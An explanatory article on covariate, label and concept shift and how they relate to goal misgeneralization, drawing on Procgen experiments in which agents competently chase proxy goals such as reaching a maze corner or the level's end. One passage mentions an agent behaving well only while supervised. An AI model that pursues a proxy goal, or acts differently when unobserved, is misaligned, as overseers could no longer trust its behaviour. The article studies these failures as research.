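# Covariate, label and concept shift compared with goal misgeneralization

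## What are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data the system processes in use. Textbook methods assume there is no such difference, and therefore that a rule that works on past examples will work on future ones. In practice, a hospital buys scanners from another maker, spammers change their wording, and a camera system trained on daytime images has to work at night. Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift are the standard names for three forms of distribution shift. Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how to adapt a model from one set of conditions to another, use these categories to work out whether the problem can be fixed. Goal misgeneralization also appears when conditions change. A trained agent stays competent in the new conditions but acts as if pursuing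 a goal its designer did not intend, and it is not obvious where this failure belongs in the scheme.

### Inputs, targets and their distributions

The three names come from supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that pair an input x with a target y. The input might be an image, a list of symptoms or the record of a card payment. Statisticians call the measurements in the input covariates, while machine-learning researchers mostly call them features. The target is what the system has to predict, and it is also called a label or class when it is one of a few categories.

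The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of input and target. Adding up over all targets leaves the marginal distribution P(x), which is how often each input occurs whatever its target. Adding up over all inputs leaves P(y), how often each target occurs. A conditional distribution holds one variable fixed: P(y|x) is the probability of a target given the input, which is the thing a predictor tries to learn, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the target. The joint distribution then factorizes in two ways:

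P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Both equations hold for any data, but a change to only one factor in the left-hand equation may change both factors in the other.

The training distribution gives the probability of each situation while the system is learning, and the deployment distribution gives it while the system is in use. The support of a distribution is the set of situations with a probability above zero.

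### The definitions, with a case of each

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, went through a scattered literature and proposed one set of terms for it. Dataset shift, their name for the whole subject, is any case in which the joint distribution differs between training and deployment. They then sort problems by the direction of causation. In card fraud, they reason, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so x causes y. In medical diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms, so y causes x. For problems of the fraud type they write the joint distribution as P(y|x)P(x), for problems of the diagnosis type as P(x|y)P(y), and they classify a shift by the factor that has changed:

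- Covariate shift appears only in problems where x causes y. P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.
- Prior probability shift, which most authors now call label shift, appears only in problems where y causes x. P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept shift appears in both. Where x causes y, P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same; where y causes x, P(x|y) changes and P(y) stays the same.

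Suppose that 90 per cent of the card payments in a bank's training data are domestic and 10 per cent are foreign, and that 1 per cent of the domestic payments and 10 per cent of the foreign ones are fraudulent. The bank then takes on customers who travel, and half of all payments are now foreign. This is covariate shift, because the mix of payments has changed but the fraud rate for each kind has not. A predictor that learned the two rates correctly is still correct. However, the overall share of fraud has risen from 1.9 to 5.5 per cent. A change in P(y) therefore does not prove label shift, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) stress in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*.

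Covariate shift is harmless in one sense, because the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. If a smoking ban changes the population's habits, the cancer risk of a person with given habits does not change. Covariate shift does harm when the model is imperfect. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve fits best where the training inputs were dense, so its predictions become wrong if the inputs move along the curve.

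Shai Ben-David describes a worse case in the closing discussion of the same book. Every training example has the label 1, and every deployment example has the label 0. A single labelling rule can account for both if the training inputs all came from the region where the label is 1 and the deployment inputs all came from the region where it is 0. P(y|x) has not changed, so this counts as covariate shift, but nothing learned in training carries over because the deployment inputs lie outside the support of the training data. Ben-David calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless some further assumption restricts which labelling rules are possible.

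For label shift, suppose that 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and that 80 per cent of the ill and 20 per cent of the healthy cough. Of the patients who cough, 31 per cent are ill. During an epidemic the share of ill patients rises to 40 per cent, while the ill and the healthy cough at the same rates as before. Now 73 per cent of the coughing patients are ill, so the best guess about a coughing patient changes from healthy to ill. P(y|x) has changed even though P(x|y) stayed fixed, as the definition requires. Moreno-Torres and colleagues show the same effect with a single numerical input and two classes that each form a bell curve around their own centre. When the classes go from equal shares to 80 and 20 per cent, the best dividing point between them moves, so a classifier trained on equal shares puts it in the wrong place.

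A small change to the bank example produces concept shift. Payments are again 90 per cent domestic, but thieves have changed tactics, and fraud now makes up 10 per cent of domestic payments and 1 per cent of foreign ones. The inputs look the same as in training, but the predictor wrongly rates foreign payments as riskier than domestic ones. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Nobody who saw only the pictures could detect the change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest of the three to deal with.

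### Why the direction of causation comes in

Some terms from causal modelling make the causal condition in these definitions easier to understand. A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from A to B if A directly causes B. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) explains the arrow as meaning that setting A to different values, with everything else held constant, should change the probabilities of B's values. A variable's mechanism is the process that sets its value, given its direct causes. An intervention is an outside change to one mechanism that leaves the others unchanged.

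Storkey treats dataset shift as an intervention in this sense, and the rule follows. Where x causes y, P(y|x) describes the mechanism that produces y (setting aside hidden common causes), so a change in whatever produces the inputs doesn't change it. Where y causes x, the mechanism is P(x|y), and P(y|x) is an inference from effect to cause. That inference depends on both the mechanism and the base rate of y, which is why the epidemic changed P(y|x) without any change in how the disease works.

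Later authors apply the rule less strictly. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes covariate shift as the natural assumption when x causes y and label shift as a reasonable one when y causes x, and adds that both can hold together. González and colleagues give an example in which the inputs of one class all lie in one interval, those of the other class lie in a separate interval, and only the proportions of the classes change. P(x|y) stays the same, and so does P(y|x), because the interval still determines the class with certainty. Since this change meets both definitions, González and colleagues have to add their own condition to keep the two categories apart.

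Butler and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that one cannot tell from the distributions alone what happened. They imagine a model for predicting sepsis that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there are distributed differently, so investigators treat the problem as covariate shift and give more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This does not help, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the devices. In general, a change in P(y|x) can come from an altered mechanism, from a change in the distribution of a hidden common cause of x and y, or from a change in who is included in the data, and each calls for a different response.

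### When both factors change

The definitions leave a fourth case, in which P(y|x) and P(x) both change or, where y causes x, P(x|y) and P(y) both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues include it for completeness but don't name it. They say the literature doesn't discuss such shifts because they are rarer than the others and so hard "that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They are hard because every adaptation method relies on something staying the same, and here both factors change.

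The claim that such shifts are rare has not held up, at least in medicine, where Butler and colleagues describe shifts in several components at once as "more common than not". Whether they are impossible to analyse depends on the assumptions one makes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies shifts in which the ratio between the deployment and the training probability of each pair (x, y) is the product of one term that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Any shift of this form is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, which makes it possible to analyse. Even so, unlabelled inputs from deployment are not enough to identify the shift uniquely without further constraints, and the analysis requires that everything that occurs in deployment had some probability in training.

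### Where the names came from, and how far to trust them

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined "covariate shift" for the title of his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper deals with models that are too simple to match the true relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. It weights each training example by the probability of its input in deployment divided by the probability of that input in training. Shimodaira later recalled that the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari asked at a workshop in Tokyo why it was called covariate shift, which led him to conclude that his attempt to indicate the context had failed.

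According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the term "dataset shift" first appeared in the 2009 book. Storkey's chapter in that book lists six types of shift, including covariate shift, prior probability shift and biased selection of the sample, and it already ties the first two to a causal model. The list doesn't include concept shift, which other researchers had been calling "concept drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues changed "drift" to "shift" for consistency.

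Consistent terms were needed because some of the definitions of covariate shift collected in the 2012 review contradict each other. Yamazaki and co-authors define it as a change in the input distribution while P(y|x) "remains unchanged". Cieslak and Chawla say it has occurred when P(y|x) differs between two points in time, and Chawla also co-wrote the 2012 review. The review is also inconsistent about prior probability shift. Its formal definition keeps P(x|y) fixed, but its concluding list keeps P(y|x) fixed, which is a different condition, as the example of the coughing patients shows.

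These terms are still used inconsistently. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) unchanged. Since P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the inputs, it can then change only if P(x) has changed, so the definition describes a kind of covariate shift. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), define label shift as a change in the distribution of labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For the same reason, P(y|x) must then have changed, which is concept shift. Label shift also has several other names, and González and colleagues found "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift", among others. Researchers who work on continuous data streams classify shifts differently. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation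 Under Delayed Labels* (2026) contrasts "real concept drift", a change in P(y|x), with "virtual drift", a change in P(x) or P(y) that leaves the boundary between the classes valid.

There is nevertheless a mainstream usage, found in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that estimate what students know. Covariate shift changes P(x) and keeps P(y|x), label shift changes P(y) and keeps P(x|y), and concept drift changes P(y|x) and keeps P(x). These definitions no longer include the causal condition, so what causes what has to be settled separately for each problem.

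### From predictors to agents

Goal misgeneralization concerns agents, so describing it requires some terms from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened using a function the designer chose. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a trained neural network. The return is the total reward the agent collects, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected return and the policy's expected return. If the best policy would collect 1 point on average and the agent's policy collects 0.7, its regret is 0.3.

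An agent might learn to navigate mazes where the reward is always in the upper right-hand corner. Each maze, with its walls, starting point and reward position, is a level. The training distribution is a distribution over levels, and every level in its support has the reward in that corner. In causal terms, the reward's position is a variable, and the part of the maze-generating program that sets it is a mechanism. A designer who rewrites that part to put the reward elsewhere, while leaving the walls alone, performs an intervention.

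The three categories of shift carry over less easily because they were developed for predictors, in what *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls "the passive prediction setting". A model that reads scans does not affect which patient comes next, so P(x) is independent of the model and can be compared between training and deployment. The textbook also describes how this can fail once people act on predictions. If a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than those in sneakers and begins to lend accordingly, every applicant will soon wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy.

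This kind of feedback is normal for an agent. The maze agent's first turn determines which corridor it observes next. Two agents with different policies will see different distributions of inputs even in the same maze, so P(x) depends on both the policy and the levels.

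## When does an agent fail in its goal and not in its skill?

Suppose the maze agent runs on levels where the reward is no longer in the upper right-hand corner. It can fail in two ways. In a capability failure, it no longer acts effectively toward any goal and may bump into walls, go round in circles or stand still. In goal misgeneralization, it still finds its way through unfamiliar walls quickly and reliably, but it goes to the upper right-hand corner and collects nothing there. It acts as if its goal were to reach the corner, a proxy that matched the intended goal of reaching the reward on every training level. The agent may end with a return of zero in either case, so the return alone isn't enough to tell which failure has happened.

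Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), made a similar distinction in 2018. In what he called a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an unintended goal. Christiano thought malign failures were more dangerous but also easier to look for. Training makes a part of a network competent only if that part does something during training, so a malign failure has to use parts that researchers can already observe working on the training data. He conceded that the distinction is not always sharp. If a system predicts what people want and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction, a small error in the prediction, which is a lack of skill, can make a powerful search pursue the wrong goal.

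Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in trained agents in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and called the phenomenon an objective robustness failure. Their 2022 revision, which later papers usually cite as Langosco et al., uses the name "goal misgeneralization" instead. They consider it more dangerous than a failure of skill because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the intended standard.

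### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

An agent can also do something competent and unwanted because the designer rewarded the wrong thing. To keep this case separate, Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) takes a policy that earns high reward in training, puts it in a new environment without further training, and lists four possible outcomes:

- The policy behaves incompetently. This is a capability failure.
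- It behaves competently and does what people want.
- It behaves competently but undesirably, and still scores well on the original reward function. This is reward misspecification.
- It behaves competently but undesirably, and scores badly on the original reward function. This is goal misgeneralization.

A designer might want the maze agent to fetch a piece of cheese without damaging the maze, but reward it only for reaching the cheese. An agent that breaks through the walls would then get full reward, and the fault would lie in the reward function. The agent that walks to an empty corner correctly gets no reward, so the reward function is not at fault in that case.

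This test scores the new behaviour with the old reward function, which Ngo warns becomes doubtful when the environments differ a lot. "Reach the cheese" is just as clear after the cheese has moved. But when an agent goes from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to another, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward, and the same behaviour can score well on one and badly on another. Ngo therefore suggests looking at causes as well. A failure is mainly one of reward if different training rewards would easily have prevented it, and mainly one of generalization if it comes from the inductive biases of the network and the training method, which favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The maze agent's failure is clearly one of generalization, because as long as the cheese stays in the corner, no correction to the reward for reaching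 it would favour the goal of reaching the cheese over that of reaching the corner.

### What the agents did

Koch and colleagues used Procgen, a set of arcade-like games whose levels are generated by a program. They usually trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then ran them on levels that differed in a specific way. Variety in training matters because an agent that has seen little of it tends to memorize sequences of moves and stop playing competently when something changes. Goal misgeneralization requires enough variety to produce robust skills, and a proxy goal that tracks the reward in training but not afterward.

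In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, which is always at the far right during training. After training, Koch and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent mostly ignored it. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, but often it missed it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

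They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels. The agent skipped the coin and ran to the end less often as that share rose. At 2 per cent, it did so about a third as often as with no random coins. But it also died or got stuck more often, perhaps because the few random-coin levels taught it that running right doesn't always work without teaching it what to do instead. Many of these levels are distinguishing levels, in which some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. In this game a small share of them had a large effect, and theoretical work from 2025 examines how rare they can be.

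The maze with the reward in the corner comes from the same set of experiments and is based on an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. When Koch and colleagues moved the reward, a piece of cheese, to random places, the agent ignored it and still went to the upper right-hand corner. They suspect that the agents in both games learned the proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to keep going right in one game and up and right in the other.

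A second maze experiment removed this advantage. The agent was trained to reach a yellow gem placed at random, so the reward was not tied to a fixed position. When tested with a yellow star and a red gem, it sometimes got stuck in a corner but otherwise consistently went to the star. Going to the star counts as a failure only if the designer wanted gems, since training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Maze agents do not generally favour colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 of them to reach coloured shapes and found that shape usually had the stronger influence on what they went for afterwards.

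*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result about such cases. It considers two utility functions, which serve as reward functions, with exactly the same best policies in every training environment. In some other environment, however, every policy that is best for the second function does very badly on the first. A training method that might return any robustly capable agent with the best possible training behaviour might then return one that misgeneralizes. The proof shows that such an agent exists, but not that training is likely to find it. That likelihood depends on the method's inductive biases.

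Unlike in the experiments so far, the proxy in Keys and Chests, a game first suggested by Matthew Barnett, was imperfect even in training. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys and opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth looking for. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal because keys gave it something to aim for more often than the actual reward did.

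The last experiment examined the two connected networks used to train the CoinRun agent: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. Koch and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to value the end of the level as a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned to move right as a proxy for what the critic valued, so correcting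 the critic might not be enough to correct the behaviour.

### The agents-and-devices definition

Calling an agent competent when it earns no reward requires a standard of competence other than reward. Koch and colleagues first used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which says that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behavior. In the revised paper, they formalized this with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

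The method compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did. In one, the system is a device that reacts to its inputs by some rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". In the other, it is an agent that chooses actions that serve some reward function.

For the device explanation, one takes a set of possible rules d and gives each a prior weight w(d), with the weights adding up to 1. Each rule, with some allowance for error, gives the observed actions a certain probability. The weighted average of these probabilities is the device mixture:

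p_dev(τ) = Σ w(d) p(τ | d)

For the agent explanation, one takes a set of reward functions R, again with prior weights, and works out the best actions for each. One then assumes that an agent with that reward function takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over all values of ε from 0 to 1 leaves room for agents that are less than perfect. The result is the agent mixture:

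p_agt(τ) = Σ w(R) p(τ | R)

If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their method classified a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, along with one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It classified a triangle that ran in circles and another that followed the walls as devices. Random movement fitted both explanations badly and was classified as a device with a probability of 0.92.

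Koch and colleagues used this to define goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture predicts its trajectories there better than the device mixture does. They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, in an experiment that Orseau ran. The set of reward functions consisted of one for each accessible square, worth 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere, and one for the square with the actual goal, wherever it was. A device's only input was the kind of cell ahead of it in the direction of its last move.

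| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent mostly wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal vary, agent reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle columns are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better prediction. For the agent that goes to the old place, the gap of 15.9 means the agent mixture gives its path about eight million times the probability that the device mixture does. The wandering agent had memorized a single route and moved at random unless it crossed that route. Neither mixture predicts this behavior well. The probability of being an agent separates the capability failure from the other three cases, but telling goal misgeneralization from success still requires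 the reward.

This test covers easy cases. A program generated each trajectory to fit its description, without using a trained network. The devices were also at a disadvantage, because a rule that depends only on the next cell can hardly lead from anywhere on the grid to one particular square.

### A definition without probabilities

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term so that it also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, such as language models. Under its definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or brief further training. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting,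 the model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

Shah and colleagues' first condition, that a small amount of tuning would get the agent to the intended goal, has no counterpart in the agents-and-devices definition, so the two definitions can disagree. Suppose a maze agent's network cannot detect the cheese, but the agent walks competently to the corner. Its goal would have misgeneralized under the agents-and-devices definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would be a capability failure, because a small amount of tuning would not get the agent to the cheese. One could test whether the real maze agent meets the condition by training it briefly on levels with the cheese elsewhere and checking whether it learns faster than a new agent. The CoinRun agents trained with randomly placed coins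 in 2 per cent of levels had those levels from the start, so their results show what training can teach but not how close the original agent already was to doing it.

Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and they don't say how quick the tuning must be or how well the model must perform afterward. They do require that the other goal be a non-trivial task on which the model gets a near-optimal score, so much depends on what counts as non-trivial.

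### Every policy is optimal for something

Any policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what that policy does and 0 otherwise. If such reward functions carry much weight, an agent stuck against a wall counts as highly competent at staying stuck, and no behaviour counts as a capability failure. The agents-and-devices definition therefore works only with a prior that favours some reward functions over others, as noted in a comment on Ngo's essay.

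The set of goals can also be too small. If it contained only "reach the cheese", the agent that walks to the corner would look incompetent. Orseau and colleagues give an example from their own grid, where a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to another. When they assumed that each agent keeps a single goal, the device explanation fitted better, with a negative log probability of 64 against 92 for the agent explanation. When they let agents change goals partway through, the agent explanation's value fell to 30, and they classified the same trajectory as an agent's.

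Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative. In their view, every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and their method gives only a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. The weights are meant to prevent absurd results. If goals with longer descriptions get lower weights, "win at go" keeps a high weight, while a reward function that spells out every move of a wandering agent has almost none. But they found that one natural way of weighting devices, by how much computation they need, could lead to everything being classified as an agent, and they had to lower the weights of the goals to compensate.

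Koch and colleagues acknowledge that defining a useful prior over goals is generally hard, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They applied the formal definition only to the grid. For CoinRun and the maze and key environments, they inferred from the agent's behavior that it was pursuing a proxy goal.

Later measures of goal-directedness solve part of the problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse choosing between left and right scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. A goal the system cannot influence also scores 0, which rules out goals that every action serves equally well. But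 a reward function tailored to one policy can still score highly, so when the goal is unknown, researchers must again choose which goals to consider. The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any such measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that behaviour rarely distinguishes one goal from others that are slightly more or less specific. The experiments support this. "Get to the end of the level", "get to the wall" and "go right" all fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour until Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent with the keys could equally have had the goal of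 collecting every key and then opening the chests. However, this uncertainty affects the name of the proxy goal more than the diagnosis of a goal failure, because all three descriptions of the CoinRun agent's goal describe something it did competently, and none includes the coin.

Prediction is a better defence against tailored reward functions. A reward function written to match the behaviour on some levels implies nothing about other levels, whereas a real regularity in what an agent goes after should carry over. Brown and Young tested this with 108 of their maze agents. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs that included colours and shapes not seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object to three quarters of the data and used the scores to predict the choices in the remaining quarter.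 They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.73 per cent of the pairs. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent. The result shows that "this agent prefers crosses to rings" can be a testable claim about new situations, though it doesn't establish which set of goals is the right one.

### Doing without goals

Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to leave inner goals out of the definition. Suppose a designer wants an AI agent to make as many paperclips as possible within legal and ethical guidelines, but the agent learns only to maximize paperclips. It behaves as intended if it has no opportunity to break the guidelines, and it may also behave well as long as someone is watching. Calling it misaligned in these situations means appealing to its true internal goal, which nobody can observe directly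 and which may not be a coherent notion. Plaut instead proposes calling an agent aligned in any situation where it acts aligned, and focusing on whether its good behaviour generalizes to other situations. Deception then also becomes a matter of distribution shift, from supervised to unsupervised situations.

This is a good argument against Ngo's preferred definition, which identifies goals with representations of outcomes inside the network. It has less force against Koch and colleagues or Shah and colleagues, who say explicitly that a goal in their sense need not be represented in the model. The remaining dispute is whether behaviour is worth describing in terms of goals at all. In Plaut's view, the agent that walks to the corner and the agent that gets stuck have the same problem, which is that their good behaviour in training did not carry over. But we can predict where the first agent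 will go in the next maze, and that it will succeed if the cheese is on its way, while we can't make such predictions about the second. Plaut doesn't deny this. He thinks it matters whether an unsafe agent was at least aiming at safety, and he offers his framing as a complement to the goal-based one.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) formalize a similar idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. They replace the single training objective with a large collection of requirements, each consisting of a way of scoring errors, a distribution of examples and a maximum acceptable error. They then ask whether a system that meets the requirements it trained on also meets others from the same collection. They define a gap between performance on the training requirements and on the others, based on the squared amounts by which errors exceed their limits, and prove how much testing it takes to estimate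 it. With errors on a scale from 0 to 1, their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements with ten examples each, plus the same number of examples from the training requirements, to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

The proof holds however complicated the system is, so it applies to an agent with a proxy goal. But it covers only requirements from the collection that the designer wrote. If every maze in that collection has its reward in the upper right-hand corner, the agent that always goes there passes the test, however many mazes the tester draws. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions is an open problem.

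## Which of the three categories does a proxy-goal failure fall into?

When the cheese has been moved and an agent walks to an empty corner, the change in its mazes can count as covariate shift, label shift or concept shift, depending on what one takes as the input and the target. Knowing the category isn't enough to predict whether an agent will fail. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

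### The ten-cell maze

Each maze has ten dead ends, one of them in the upper right corner, and a program puts the cheese in one of the ten. The program always picks the corner in training, but at deployment it picks each dead end with probability 0.1. A separate part of the program draws the other walls by the same method in training and deployment, regardless of where the cheese is. The agent always starts in the same place.

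The input x can be the image of the whole maze at the start of an episode, and the target y can be the cell with the cheese. Using only the starting image excludes later images, which depend on the agent's own moves. The image shows the cheese, so P(y|x) is 1 for the cell with the cheese and 0 for the other nine, both in training and at deployment. P(x) changes, because the total probability of images with the cheese outside the corner rises from 0 in training to 0.9 at deployment. This fits the definition of covariate shift.

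It also fits the definition of label shift. For a given cell, the image consists of cheese in that cell and randomly drawn walls, so P(x|y) stays the same. P(y) changes because the corner's probability falls from 1 to 0.1 and every other cell's rises from 0 to 0.1. Both definitions apply because the input determines the target with certainty, as in the example of the two intervals from González and colleagues.

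The corner-seeking agent's route, however, depends on the walls and would be the same if someone erased the cheese. With the walls alone as the input, this is concept shift, because P(x) does not change but the probability that the cheese is in the corner, given the walls, falls from 1 to 0.1.

The category also depends on the choice of target. An agent has to produce moves, so one might take the best first move as y. The best move for any given image is the same as before, and only the mix of images has changed, so this is again covariate shift. It is no longer label shift, because the images in which "up" was the best move used to all have the cheese in the corner, and now many don't.

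| Input | Target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Cell with the cheese | Covariate shift and label shift |
| Walls only | Cell with the cheese | Concept shift and label shift |
| Whole image | Best first move | Covariate shift |
| Walls only | Best first move | Concept shift |

### Why the category depends on the input

Let z be any feature that one can compute from x, such as the walls. Then

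P(y|z) = Σₓ P(y|x) P(x|z)

The sum runs over all full inputs x. Even if P(y|x) stays the same, P(y|z) can change because P(x|z), the distribution of full inputs that share a given value of the coarser feature z, can change. For a given set of walls, training puts all the weight on the image with the cheese in the corner, so P(corner|walls) is 1 × 1 = 1. At deployment, ten images each have a weight of 0.1 and only one has the cheese in the corner, so P(corner|walls) is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

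Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. One example has almost the same structure as the maze. Some features are independent of the label and of all the other features, and if a model keeps only those features, covariate shift no longer holds when the overall frequency of the label changes. In another example, replacing a numerical input with a yes-or-no value for whether it exceeds a threshold has the same effect. Label shift is less fragile because it still holds when features are discarded, which is why it still appears in the table when the input is only the walls.

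Tasche also proves that covariate shift carries over to a coarser feature z, for every deployment distribution that contains only what was possible in training, exactly when z is sufficient, meaning that P(y|z) equals P(y|x) in training. The theorem assumes that training includes both positive and negative cases. If every training maze has its cheese in the corner, that assumption fails, and the walls look sufficient because both probabilities are 1. If the cheese were elsewhere in 1 per cent of training mazes, P(y|z) would be 0.99 for the walls, while P(y|x) would be 0 or 1 for the image, so the walls would not be sufficient. This can be detected from training data only if the data includes some of those mazes.

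The same thing happens in text classification. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, notes that some minorities have reclaimed slurs, so whether a message is toxic can depend on the speaker. Suppose the mix of speakers changes, but the probability that a given text from a given speaker is toxic stays the same. A classifier that takes both text and speaker as input then faces covariate shift, while for a classifier that takes only the text, P(y|x) has changed. Michel, following earlier work on concept drift, attributes such changes in P(y|x) to an unknown context.

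### What the direction of causation settles

Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where x causes y and label shift only where y causes x. This rule decides between them when x is the whole image and y is the cheese's cell. The program picks a cell and then draws the image, so y causes x and the change is label shift. If y is instead the best first move, the maze determines the move, so the change is covariate shift.

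The rule therefore gives one answer once somebody has chosen an input and a target, but it does not help to choose them. It also gives no answer for the walls and the cheese's cell, since neither causes the other. The rule is useful in a different situation, where the deployment inputs are available but the targets are not. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that nobody can then know in advance whether covariate shift or label shift has occurred, although estimates based on the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously. Knowing whether the input causes the target or the target causes the input is a reason to prefer one assumption over the other.

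*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts the shifts an agent can face by which of five parts of the process has changed: the distribution of initial states, the way states produce observations, the way the policy runs on its hardware, the way actions change the state, or the way rewards depend on what happens. The layout of a scene is part of the initial state, so moving the cheese changes the distribution of initial states but not the reward mechanism. This describes what the designer did more closely than any of the three older categories does.

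But the answer still depends on which variables the state description includes. If it includes the walls and the agent's position but not the cheese, moving the cheese becomes a change in the reward mechanism, because the probability that entering the corner brings a reward falls from 1 to 0.1. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which leaving out a variable hides a shift. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so the distribution of observations is the same until the agent moves.

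### What training leaves open

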